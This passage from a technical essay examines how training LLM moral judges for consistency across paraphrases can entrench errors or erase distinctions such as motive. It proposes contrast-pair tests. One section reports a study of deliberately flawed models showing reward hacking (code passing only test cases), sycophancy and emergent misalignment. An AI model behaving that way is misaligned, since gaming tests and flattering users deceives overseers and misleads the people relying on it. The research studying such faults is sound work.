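Poor rewordings can explain why a penalty fails, but good ones don't guarantee success, as Sadrieh and Štefánik's hand-checked templates show. Recent pipelines use much better paraphrasers than the guard-model study did. For *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol paraphrased questions about values, and a second model checked that the original answer options were still valid. When too few paraphrases of a question passed, the researchers wrote the rest themselves. If a paraphrase of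 the diary scenario left out Maya's motive, it would still pass this check, because "acceptable" and "wrong" would still be valid options even though the right choice between them might have changed.

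## When models become consistent without judging better

A consistency penalty falls whenever a judge's outputs for two wordings move closer together, whatever verdict they move toward. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, found an extreme case with MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. Its answers sometimes changed when the researchers reworded a question, so they trained it only to give both wordings the same probabilities of "yes" and "no". Before the first pass through the training data was over, the model was answering "Yes" to every question. Its answers hardly depended on the wording any more, but its accuracy had dropped to the level of guessing.

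A developer would notice a collapse like that immediately. A model that settles on one answer per scenario is harder to notice, because its verdicts still vary between scenarios and look like judgments.

### How one answer takes over

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyze a related method, which rewards a model when its answer agrees with its other answers to the same question. In the simplest version of their model, the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample matches it. If two answers have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, training changes the ratio between them at the rate

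$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}=p_1-p_2$$

Suppose a judge calls a borderline act "wrong" 55% of the time and "acceptable" 45% of the time. The difference of 0.10 in favor of "wrong" grows during training until the judge almost always says "wrong". If the split were reversed, the judge would end up almost always saying "acceptable", because the formula includes nothing about the act itself.

Developers can add an exploration bonus so that the model still sometimes gives the less common answer. But Hwang and Hwang prove that a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes their ranking, so it can't correct a wrong majority. On mathematics problems, a bonus for rare answers kept more correct answers among the model's samples but lowered accuracy on a single attempt.

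Hejabi and colleagues' majority-vote training works on a similar principle, which fits their finding that it helped little on tasks where the model was already weak. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes models whose self-assigned reward keeps rising during long training while their true accuracy falls.

Training with a second wording offers some protection against settling on a consistent but wrong answer. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained on majority votes wrote correct steps for a mathematics problem but then gave "0" as the final answer, apparently because its samples agreed on that answer. When the answers to a question and to its rephrased version each served as the training signal for the other, training stayed stable on one dataset but still collapsed on another.

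Moral verdicts seem especially likely to become consistent without becoming better, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that flips are concentrated in scenarios on which a model is already split. Choosing one verdict by coin toss for each of those scenarios, and giving it for every wording, could remove most of the flips.

### A more decisive model

In October 2026, Marius De Kuthy Meurers, Aaron Parisi and Bernd Bohnet of Google DeepMind described a moral example of the same gap in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They hoped that a model trained to argue well about moral dilemmas would also judge them better. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to confirm that no action could fulfill both conflicting duties. Gemma 4 4B, a small open model, wrote eight arguments at a time about each dilemma from the standpoint of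 an assigned ethical theory. It then compared every pair of its arguments, in both orders, and training made it more likely to write arguments like the winners.

The researchers tested the model on three other datasets. In MoralChoice, the model chooses between two actions, and they checked whether its verdict stayed the same when the options were reordered. ELEPHANT contains posts from people asking for advice. Moral sycophancy here means siding with the narrator no matter which party to the conflict tells the story, and accepting the framing means taking the user's assumptions for granted. In MORABLES, the model picks which of five morals fits a fable. The table gives percentages. Its last two columns are for the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt, chosen either with the test in mind or at random.

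| Measure | Before training | After training | Four chosen examples | Four random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed with option order, ambiguous scenarios | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 | 48.8 |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 | 81.4 |
| Correct morals for fables | 56.5 | 53.4 | not comparable | not comparable |

Training more than halved how often the model's verdict flipped when a scenario was reworded, but sycophancy barely changed and accuracy on the fables fell by 3.1 points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.8). The rise in framing acceptance is less certain, because the model scored its own replies. When a larger Gemma model scored the same replies, the rate also rose, from 54.3% to 58.6%. The two models' scores give such different rates of framing acceptance that only the direction of the change is meaningful.

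The worked examples suggest that it is easy to keep a model's verdicts stable when the order of the options changes. Even random examples reduced reversals more than training did, but they made the model accept the user's framing in most of its replies. The chosen examples lowered sycophancy considerably, so the model was capable of better behavior. But they also made it accept the framing far more often, and it called 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios irresolvable, up from 5.

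The model didn't become more stable at its other task either, which was comparing pairs of arguments written by people. The share of its preferences that reversed when the arguments were swapped rose from 29.9% to 38.5%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to reach them from the nearest available premise, the one the user supplied. If that's right, training can make a judge less sensitive to one irrelevant feature and more sensitive to another.

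This is indirect evidence about training on rewordings. The reward was for the quality of the arguments and didn't penalize different verdicts on paraphrases. The model became more consistent when the options were reordered, but the descriptions of the events stayed the same. The team also used one small model and trained each version only once. Two variants, one with synthetic dilemmas and one that also trained the model's hidden reasoning, likewise became more consistent without judging better. The loss of accuracy may come from the more assertive style that the reward favored, so the study doesn't show that consistency itself caused the loss. It does show that someone who measured only the first row of the table would have wrongly reported an improvement in moral judgment.

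### Flawed models that learn to agree with themselves

Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested consistency training directly, on models with known faults. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, which gave them 108 deliberately flawed models:

- Reward hacking means gaming the way a task is scored, for example by writing code that works only for the test cases.
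- Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after training on narrow bad examples, here risky financial advice.
- Sycophancy, in this experiment, means confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.
- The models with a spurious correlation rated restaurant reviews as positive if they mentioned the ambiance.

They then applied seven consistency methods and measured each fault again. In five of the methods, the model generates its own training answers, for instance by writing three and keeping the one it is most confident in. The other two, bias-augmented and activation consistency training, train a model to respond to an altered prompt as it does to a clean one. The first column below covers all seven methods at 7 to 20 billion parameters, with some larger runs. The other columns give the average change in percentage points, so a minus sign means less of the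 fault.

| Fault | Runs in which it decreased | Five methods with self-generated answers | Activation training | Bias-augmented training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The largest reductions deserve some suspicion. After activation and bias-augmented training, the models averaged only 28% and 26% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%. The averages for the other methods were about 52%. A model that can no longer answer ordinary questions may stop reward hacking because it has lost the ability. (The paper's MMLU averages by model and by method are hard to reconcile, so this remains a suspicion.)

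Africa and Mani explain the pattern by arguing that consistency training disrupts faults that take many forms and reinforces stable ones. As evidence, they compared the training answers produced by a small and a large Llama model. The answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, where the replies followed a fixed formula of approval and praise. The pattern can change with model size. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking increased in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, perhaps because larger models carry it out more coherently. That result comes from a single random seed.

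### Choosing the highest-scoring answer

Africa and Mani also prove a result about methods that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, such as the model's confidence. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ shows the fault, and let $S_{(k)}$ be the highest score among $k$ independent answers. The probability that the chosen answer shows the fault is

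$$P(\text{fault in chosen answer})=E\big[\eta(S_{(k)})\big]$$

Taking the best of more answers can only raise the top score. So choosing the top answer makes the fault more common if $\eta$ rises with the score, makes it rarer if $\eta$ falls, and doesn't change how common it is if $\eta$ is flat.

For a small invented case, suppose half of a judge's answers get a high score and half a low one. Among the high-scoring answers, 60% side unfairly with the narrator, compared with 20% of the low-scoring ones, so a random answer is unfair 40% of the time. With three answers, the chance that at least one scores high is $1-0.5^3=0.875$. The chosen answer is then unfair with probability

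$$0.875\times0.6+0.125\times0.2=0.55$$

If the two percentages were swapped, the result would be 25%. If both were 40%, the result would stay at 40% however many answers the judge wrote.

Africa and Mani found that $\eta$ varied by less than 10 points for most combinations of method and fault. Choosing answers by score should therefore have made little difference, yet the faults changed a lot. In tests on reward hacking, keeping a single answer without choosing worked about as well as choosing among up to 16.

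They conclude that most of the effect comes from a shift in the training distribution. Taken together, the answers a method collects differ in style and content from what the flawed model usually writes, and training on them moves the model toward that different mixture. To check this, they trained models on their own most probable answer to each prompt, with no scoring. Reward hacking decreased in 70% of those runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, results similar to or better than those of most of the consistency methods.

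Sycophancy is the exception. Training on the single most probable answer left it almost unchanged (−0.7 points), while four of the five methods with self-generated answers raised it by 4 to 8 points. Scoring, filtering or revising the answers therefore seems to affect sycophancy. However, most of the paired comparisons were too small to confirm this, and some methods also sampled their answers more randomly. Africa and Mani consider the full causal explanation an open question.

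A developer can't predict how consistency training will affect a moral judge from the training rule alone, because the effect also depends on the answers the judge gives before training. Africa and Mani use this to reconcile their results with those of Irpan and colleagues, who found that the same two methods reduced sycophancy. Irpan and colleagues started from ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were mostly sound. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so even their answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic.

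### When the anchor wording is the biased one

The same thing can happen with rewordings, where the anchor is usually the text a person originally wrote. In an invented example, the original is, "Maya snooped in her brother's diary because she feared he would hurt himself. He had told her she could read it whenever she was worried." Maya had permission, so suppose independent readers call the act acceptable whether the verb is "snooped" or "read".

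The judge has learned to react to "snooped". It gives "wrong" a probability of 0.80 for the original wording, and 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 for four rewordings with neutral verbs. The table shows where training would end for this scenario alone if it made all five probabilities equal.

| Training target | Probability of "wrong" | Rewordings that disagree with the original | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
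| None (before training) | 0.20 to 0.80 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Judge's initial output on the original | 0.80 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| Average of the five outputs | 0.38 | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Majority verdict | near 0 | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 |

Training with any of the three targets eliminates disagreement. With the original as a fixed anchor, the judge goes from one mistake to five, because training spreads its reaction to "snooped" to texts that don't contain the word. The judge may also start condemning worried relatives in other scenarios.

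Voting works here only because the biased wording is outnumbered. If a paraphraser tended to write "snooped", "pried" or "sneaked a look", the majority would be wrong too. Outside ethics, *Same Question, Different Answers* reports that models often get a factual or mathematical question right in at least one wording even when they get it wrong in others. The model can produce the right answer in those cases, but a consistency penalty doesn't distinguish it from the wrong ones.

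A human label of "acceptable" on the original would pull all five versions the right way, unless "snooped" had swayed the annotators as well.

The bias also becomes harder to find. Before training, anyone who swapped "snooped" for "read" would have seen the verdict change and noticed the problem. After training, the swap no longer changes the verdict. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues similarly warn that their own model's greater consistency would hide its tendency to accept a user's premises.

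### What an inconsistency proves

Consistency is still useful, because if two texts deserve the same verdict and a judge gives them different ones, at least one verdict is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses this fact to test models on tasks where nobody can check the answers directly. When asked to decide on bail, GPT-3.5, now a very old model, was sometimes more likely to grant it to a suspect who had committed more crimes. We can tell that such a pair of decisions is indefensible without knowing the right decision in either case, but the check doesn't show which one is wrong.

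Nokhiz and colleagues go further and call coherence a necessary precursor to alignment, since developers have nothing stable to align if a model's answers contradict its own commitments. This is right as a requirement on the finished judge, because a judge that is correct on every text must give the same verdict on any two texts that deserve it. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong, as MedGemma's uniform "Yes" showed.

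A little arithmetic shows how far agreement can go toward accuracy. Take scenarios with two possible verdicts, one of them right, and two wordings that deserve the same verdict. Let $F$ be the share of scenarios on which the judge's verdicts differ, and $B$ the share on which it is wrong both times. Each disagreement contains exactly one error, so the average error rate is

$$\frac{F}{2}+B$$

Now suppose training removes every disagreement, settles a share $c$ of them on the right verdict, and leaves the other scenarios alone. The error rate becomes

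$$(1-c)F+B$$

This is an improvement only if $c$ is greater than one half. With $F=14\%$ and $B=10\%$, the judge starts with an error rate of 17%. Once the flip rate reaches zero, the error rate can be anywhere from 10% to 24%, depending on $c$. Making the verdicts agree does not change $B$, the rate of errors that the judge makes under both wordings.

The case for consistency training therefore rests on $c$ being high, and sometimes it probably is. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) studies systems that look up documents before answering. Rewarding agreement across paraphrases, without rewarding correct answers, raised accuracy on trivia questions from 51.5% to 61.0%. The paper attributes this to correct answers being easier to reproduce than invented ones, which are likely to change when the question is rephrased. That makes sense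 for trivia, where a question has many possible wrong answers. But when a moral judgment model chooses between two verdicts, only one is wrong, and a prejudice will produce that same error under every phrasing.

Among existing models, the more consistent ones also tend to be more accurate. Paleka and Sudhir (2024) found in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that forecasters whose predictions fit together better were also more accurate. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.79 between accuracy and consistency across paraphrases for larger models, although weaker models tended to be consistent and often wrong. Consistency is therefore a reasonable clue to how accurate an unfamiliar model is, but these correlations are a poor guide to what happens when a developer trains for consistency, because training can raise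 consistency without improving whatever linked it to accuracy.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems* defends consistent errors on the ground that they are more predictable than erratic ones. This argument holds for scenarios the judge would get wrong under any wording, but not for Maya's, where four of the five verdicts were right before training. Disagreements between verdicts are also useful to a developer, who can send the scenarios that produce them to human annotators before training the disagreement away.

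The order of the steps matters for the same reason. Africa and Mani recommend first correcting stable faults such as sycophancy, with supervised training or human feedback, and testing the model again after consistency training. Coherence may be necessary eventually, but enforcing it before correcting these faults can entrench them.

Accurate labels can prevent this collapse because they show the model which answer to give for both wordings. When Sadanandan and Behzadan added the correct answers for both wordings to MedGemma's training, the collapse disappeared. Flips fell from 14.6% to 4.4% of 158 questions, and the number of correct answers went from 133 to 130, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On X-rays from a different collection, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. However, they did not report training on the correct answers alone, so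 the labels may account for most of the improvement.

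## Testing whether moral distinctions have been erased

A judge that hasn't collapsed may still have lost a particular distinction, such as the difference a motive makes. Ordinary test scenarios rarely reveal this, because few of them are paired with a scenario that differs only in the motive. A better test is a contrast pair, two nearly identical texts that differ in a morally relevant fact and so deserve different verdicts. The diary sentence with and without Maya's fear is one example.

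### How training removes a difference

Suppose a judge scores how wrong an act is, from 0 to 1, and the correct scores are 0.2 for the diary sentence and 0.8 for the version without a motive. A paraphraser produced the second text from the first, so the developer penalizes any difference between their scores $r_1$ and $r_2$. With squared error and a penalty of strength $a$, training minimizes

$$(r_1-0.2)^2+(r_2-0.8)^2+a(r_1-r_2)^2$$

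At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero:

$$(r_1-0.2)+a(r_1-r_2)=0,\qquad (r_2-0.8)-a(r_1-r_2)=0$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

$$r_2-r_1=\frac{0.6}{1+2a}$$

The learned gap is the true gap divided by $1+2a$. At $a=10$, the strength Wu and colleagues used for reward models, a gap of 0.6 shrinks to about 0.029, and the two scores become 0.486 and 0.514. The penalty shrinks an accidental gap, such as one caused by the word "snooped", by the same factor, so whether it removes moral gaps or accidental ones depends on which pairs the developer gives it.

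This calculation assumes that training can adjust each score freely. In a real network, the scores depend on shared weights, so labels on other scenarios may preserve the distinction, or the shrinkage may spread to scenarios the paraphraser never touched. The calculation also understates the shrinkage in one respect, because it gives the distorted text its own correct label, which a rewording normally lacks. Without the second term, the minimum is $r_1=r_2=0.2$ for any positive $a$, so the gap disappears.

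A slightly larger model shows how much a low rate of distortion matters. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of labeled scenarios with an excusing motive (correct score 0.2) and without one (0.8), and the judge gives the same score to all scenarios of the same kind. Each original has one rewording, and a share $\rho$ of the rewordings that should mention the motive omit it. Only those pairs link the two kinds of scenario, so the gap between the judge's two scores is $0.6/(1+2a\rho)$.

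| Share of rewordings that lost the motive | Learned gap at $a=10$ |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 |
| 1% | 0.50 |
| 3% | 0.38 |
| 5% | 0.30 |

An error rate of 5% would halve the gap.

Copied labels do more damage as their share of the training data grows. Suppose the training data include 100 scenarios with no stated motive, 90 of them labeled "wrong". A paraphraser then drops the motive from 60 rewordings of other scenarios, and each rewording keeps the original scenario's label, "acceptable". Now $90/160$, or about 56%, of the texts without a motive are labeled "wrong". A judge that can't otherwise tell these texts apart will lower its probability of "wrong" from 0.90 to 0.56. With 20 more such rewordings, it would reach 0.50.

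If 3% of rewordings are distorted, five rewordings of each of 400 scenarios will include 60 distorted ones. The damage these do depends on how many genuine examples of the same kind the dataset has, so a rare kind of scenario can lose its correct verdict even when the overall distortion rate looks acceptable.

### Judges that miss small changes of fact

Some models were poor at these distinctions without any training on rewordings. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (August 2025), Schröder and colleagues took 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies and changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, to alter the meaning. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded set, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both sets to four language models.

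| Change to the scenario | Human ratings | GPT-4o-mini ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him" → "to shave him" | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release "wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| "Broke" → "took" a wounded combatant's hand to gain information | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |

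Across the 30 scenarios, human ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42, and Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.18. Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, was only slightly closer to humans, at 1.25. Every model's ratings had correlated with the human ones at 0.97 or above on the original wording, so agreement on familiar scenarios did not reveal these differences.

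The average change in human ratings probably overstates how much a good judge's ratings should change. Some of the new scenarios are bizarre, such as closing an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito", and people disagreed widely about them, so part of the change may reflect confusion. This doesn't justify GPT-4o-mini's nearly unchanged rating in the prisoner case, where the new meaning is clear.

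In an older example, Fitzgerald (2024, *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*) tested a small classifier trained on Moral Stories, a dataset of short scenarios with a moral and an immoral ending. The classifier got 99.55% of 2,000 ordinary test items right. Fitzgerald then made 188 small edits that reversed the correct label, and accuracy fell to 51.58%.

The classifier had only two labels to choose from and made almost no errors on the originals, so that figure means it kept its old verdict about half the time when the verdict should have changed. It did worst on the 23 items where the edit replaced an object, getting 26% correct. In one of these, a child gives her classmates candy cigarettes instead of real ones.

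The same classifier also changed verdicts when it should not have. Fitzgerald added misleading moral language to 328 items without changing the events, as in "Sam behaves morally by shooting the man who took his parking space", and accuracy fell to 71.65%. A model can therefore be both too sensitive to wording and too insensitive to facts, and making it less sensitive to wording does not necessarily make it more sensitive to facts. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Fitzgerald alone wrote the edits and decided the new labels.

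Newer models do respond to context. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. Each variation spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned a stranger into a relative. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Among 132 people surveyed on 20 of the scenarios, the average shifts were 8 to 12 points.

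The models did not always shift on the same scenarios as people, though. Of six models, each chosen as its developer's closest to human opinion, GPT-4o-mini agreed with people most often on the unaltered dilemmas (65%). OpenHermes, an older open model, agreed on only 35%, yet its shifts matched people's more closely than GPT-4o-mini's did for two of the three kinds of variation. Twenty scenarios are too few for a firm ranking, but the result is another reason to test sensitivity separately from accuracy.

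The judgments of newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than those of their predecessors when context was added. This result is hard to interpret because lower sensitivity is a fault only if the added context should affect the judgment, and people disagree about whether it is more acceptable to break a rule for a relative than for a stranger.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* reached an optimistic conclusion about eight models in July 2026, but its test can't detect over-invariance. The researchers only added irrelevant material to the cases, so both versions of each case deserved the same answer, and a model that overlooked a motive in both would pass. Their evidence that models do well on the original cases comes from earlier comparisons with people.

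These studies show that judges can miss small changes of fact. None of them tested consistency training, so they don't show that training on rewordings makes judges miss more of these changes.

### When robustness training causes the fault

The problem has been demonstrated in image research. For years, researchers had trained image classifiers to ignore any change to the pixels below a fixed size, assuming that such a small change could not alter what the image showed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) proved this assumption false for handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They found changes within the permitted size that, for instance, turned a 3 into a 5, and asked 40 people to label the altered images.

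When people saw a new digit in an altered image, an ordinary classifier often missed the change, and the robust classifiers missed it more often. With changes of up to 0.4 in each pixel's brightness (on a scale from 0 to 1), the ordinary classifier agreed with the new human label 51% of the time, while five robust ones agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. Across a series of classifiers trained to resist increasingly large changes, agreement with people fell steadily.

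One classifier had a proof that its accuracy would stay at 87% or higher under any change of this size. On 50 images of digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but an answer counted as accurate if it matched the *original* label, even when the alteration had changed the digit. A flip rate has the same weakness, because agreement with the original verdict counts as success even when the paraphrase has changed which verdict is right.

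Tramèr and colleagues also proved that no simple measure of similarity can remove the problem. If a measure always placed texts with the same correct label closer together than texts with different ones, anyone who had it could label a new text correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbor. Building such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the original task. For moral scenarios, a perfect test of equivalence would amount to a perfect judge. An imperfect test is still useful, especially for narrow changes such as clause order, but a developer shouldn't expect a general-purpose filter to decide the hard cases correctly.

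The same reasoning applies to text. If some inputs in a supposedly equivalent set deserve different answers, a judge that gives them all the same verdict must be wrong about some of them. Frias's broken instructions, which scored as more similar to the originals than many faithful restatements did, correspond to the altered digits.

The size of the effect in image research does not carry over to paraphrase training. Image researchers trained models against the most damaging change they could find within a large set, while paraphrase training uses a handful of rewordings that have usually passed some checks. A developer can also inspect the rewordings and discard the bad ones, but could not check every image within a given distance of an original.

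Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) provide closer evidence in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, which looks for the same trade-off in text. Their main task was deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They tested two training methods. SAFER randomly replaces words with supposed synonyms and keeps the original label, so it is a crude form of paraphrase augmentation. A2T is a more traditional method that trains on deliberately difficult word swaps.

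In the table, a synonym failure means that a search found synonym swaps that changed a correct answer. An antonym failure means that replacing one word with its opposite left the answer unchanged when it should have changed. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Synonym failures | Antonym failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Normal | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| | SAFER | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
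| | A2T | 84.4 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| RoBERTa | Normal | 87.7 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| | SAFER | 86.2 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| | A2T | 87.0 | 19.8 | 56.8 |

SAFER cut synonym failures by more than two-thirds but raised antonym failures by 6 to 11 points. Ordinary accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy and robustness to synonyms would have missed the problem. A2T reduced synonym failures less but did almost no harm. Training on rewordings therefore carries a real risk of this fault but does not inevitably cause it.

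SAFER's poor synonyms may explain part of the difference. The method picks them from a word's nearest neighbors in an embedding, and one published example changes "have continued to operate" to "have incessant to operate". Antonym swaps do not always change the correct answer, so the reported failure rates are probably too high, although this doesn't explain why they rose. When the researchers instead added or removed "not" on the same task, they found no significant trade-off. It is still unknown how much a modern paraphraser would harm a moral judge, and developers have to measure this for each judge.

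### A paired test

An artificial example shows why the test needs both paraphrase pairs and contrast pairs. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) built a classifier to tell points on a small sphere from points on a larger one around it. The classifier ignored 10 of the points' 500 coordinates but was still nearly perfect on ordinary test points.

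But someone who knew which coordinates the classifier ignored could move a point from the small sphere to the large one without changing the classifier's answer. They could also change its answer by moving a point around the large sphere, where the right answer stays the same. Each test found faults on only one of the spheres. A judge that ignores motive resembles this classifier because it can do well on most scenarios while missing one of the many things that matter.

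For a moral judge, the test could run as follows:

1. Choose scenarios that were not in the training data, and write several versions of each. Some should keep the facts and others should change exactly one, such as the motive, consent, knowledge or the person who acted.
2. Collect verdicts from independent judges, as when testing equivalence. Keep a contrast pair only if the verdicts differ, and a paraphrase pair only if they do not.
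3. Run the judge on every version before and after training. If its answers vary at random, repeat the runs.
4. Train a second copy for just as long on the original texts alone, because any further training can change verdicts.
5. Report the results separately for each kind of fact.

The size of the edits needs attention in the first step. Contrast pairs usually differ by a few words and paraphrases by many, so a judge could do badly or well because of how it reacts to the amount of change. The remedy is to include small and large edits of both kinds:

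| | Few words changed | Most words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Same motive | Maya read her brother's journal because she feared he would hurt himself. | Afraid that her brother might come to harm by his own hand, Maya looked at what he had written in his diary. |
| Different motive | Maya read her brother's diary because she feared he would outshine her. | Hoping to find something to tease her brother about, Maya looked at what he had written in his diary. |

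To make small edits that preserve the facts, a developer can borrow a prompt from van Nuenen and Sachdeva that asks a model to change a single irrelevant detail, alter no more than 10% of the text, and leave relationships, intentions and outcomes alone. For contrast pairs, the prompt can instead ask the model to change one intention and nothing else. The paraphraser should be a different model from the one that wrote the training data, since the judge may have learned to recognize that model's style.

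Here is an invented result for 200 scenarios. Each scenario has an original wording, a paraphrase and a version with one fact changed. The changed fact is the motive in 100 scenarios and consent in the other 100. Judges A and B are copies of the same model, trained on different sets of rewordings.

| Measure | Before training | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals judged correctly | 85% | 88% | 87% |
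| Paraphrase pairs with the same verdict | 82% | 94% | 96% |
| Motive pairs with both verdicts right | 68% | 77% | 8% |
| Consent pairs with both verdicts right | 72% | 79% | 76% |
| Average score gap, paraphrase pairs | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Average score gap, motive pairs | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

Judge A improved on both kinds of pair, while Judge B improved on paraphrases by ignoring motive. A developer who looked only at the first two rows would see little difference between the two judges and would probably choose B for its higher agreement.

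The contrast rows count a pair as correct only if both verdicts are right, because a judge that gets both versions backwards also gives different verdicts. Score gaps can reveal a loss of sensitivity before any verdict changes. B's gaps for paraphrases and for motive both shrank by a factor of five, as they would under the penalty in the first calculation with $a=2$. In A, the paraphrase gap shrank but the motive gap remained.

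Judge A's gain on motive is less certain than B's loss. Suppose 14 of the 100 motive pairs went from failing to passing and 5 went the other way. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time. A developer who mainly wants to rule out harm should decide beforehand how large a loss on contrast pairs is tolerable, such as 3 points. The developer should then accept the trained judge only if the confidence interval excludes any larger loss. With 100 pairs, the interval will usually be too wide to do so, and the test may need a thousand pairs or more.

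The second step will remove scenarios on which people are divided, but these can go into a separate test. If 30% of people condemn one version and 45% condemn the other, the judge's probability of condemning should be about 15 points higher for the second version. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* compares human and model shifts in a similar way.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to drop doubtful rewordings. Suppose 2,500 of 50,000 rewordings are distorted, and a filter rejects 80% of those along with 20% of the faithful ones. That leaves 500 distorted rewordings among 38,500, or 1.3%. In the earlier model with $a=10$, the gap between scenarios with and without a motive would recover from 0.30 to 0.48. But the filter would also remove 9,500 faithful rewordings. These are unlikely to be a random selection, because filters tend to reject rewordings whose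 wording differs most from the original, and those probably do the most to stop a judge from relying on particular phrases.

Relabeling keeps these texts for training. If people review the 60 rewordings that lost their motive and label 54 of them "wrong", the share of motiveless texts labeled "wrong" returns to 90%. Each reworded text also forms a contrast pair with its original, so the paraphraser's mistakes become examples of distinctions the judge should learn. People have to find the distorted texts and judge them again. Using a language model would reduce that work, but it might give "shave" the same label as "shame".

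A developer who has an estimate of how likely each rewording is to be equivalent can weight the penalty by it:

$$\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m}w_j\,D\big(P_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x_j)\big)$$

where $w_j$ is the estimated probability that rewording $\tilde x_j$ deserves the same verdict as the original $x$. Nothing has to be thrown away, and a doubtful text does less harm. If 5% of rewordings are distorted and all of those get a weight of 0.3, the gap in the earlier model is 0.46 instead of 0.30. But the weights have to be good estimates. Embedding similarity would be a bad choice, since Frias's change from "withhold" to "administer" would get a weight of 0.96, more than many faithful paraphrases. Even accurate weights have a cost, because they weaken the pressure toward agreement on exactly those paraphrases that are hard to verify.

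These three remedies limit the damage from bad rewordings but do not teach the judge to notice anything, except where relabeling adds new examples. Training on contrast pairs does this directly. If text $x^-$ deserves a higher wrongness score than text $x^+$, the developer can require a margin $m$ between them:

$$L_{\text{margin}}=\max\big(0,\;m-[r(x^-)-r(x^+)]\big)$$

The loss is zero once the gap reaches $m$. With $m=0.3$, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 give a loss of 0.28, even though the verdicts already differ.

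Chen and colleagues tried something similar with the model's internal representations. For an original $x$, a version with synonyms $x_s$ and a version with an antonym $x_a$, they added the loss

$$\max\big(0,\;d(x,x_s)+m-d(x,x_a)\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two representations. This trains the model to place the antonym version farther from the original than the synonym version, by at least $m$. For RoBERTa, antonym failures fell from 55.9% to 33.0% and ordinary accuracy stayed at about 87%. The cost was in robustness to synonyms. Failures fell only from 30.9% to 27.5%, compared with 10.0% under SAFER. Giving the new loss more weight also lowered ordinary accuracy.

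A margin can make the judge exaggerate moral differences. If 40% of people condemn one version of a scenario and 50% condemn the other, a required gap of 0.3 is too large, so the margin should follow the human gap where one is known. The judge may also learn to respond to the wording of an edit instead of the fact it changes. If every contrast pair about consent adds the words "with his permission", the judge can pass by reacting to that phrase, and will then miss consent worded as "he had told her to go ahead". Contrast pairs, like paraphrases, therefore need varied wording.

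For reward models, Srivastava and colleagues combined both demands in a method called Crome, which uses causal pairs with a winner and ties under unrelated questions. To make a causal pair, a language model lists the qualities that make an answer to a given question good, then worsens a good answer or improves a weak one in a single respect. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores in a pair, the loss is

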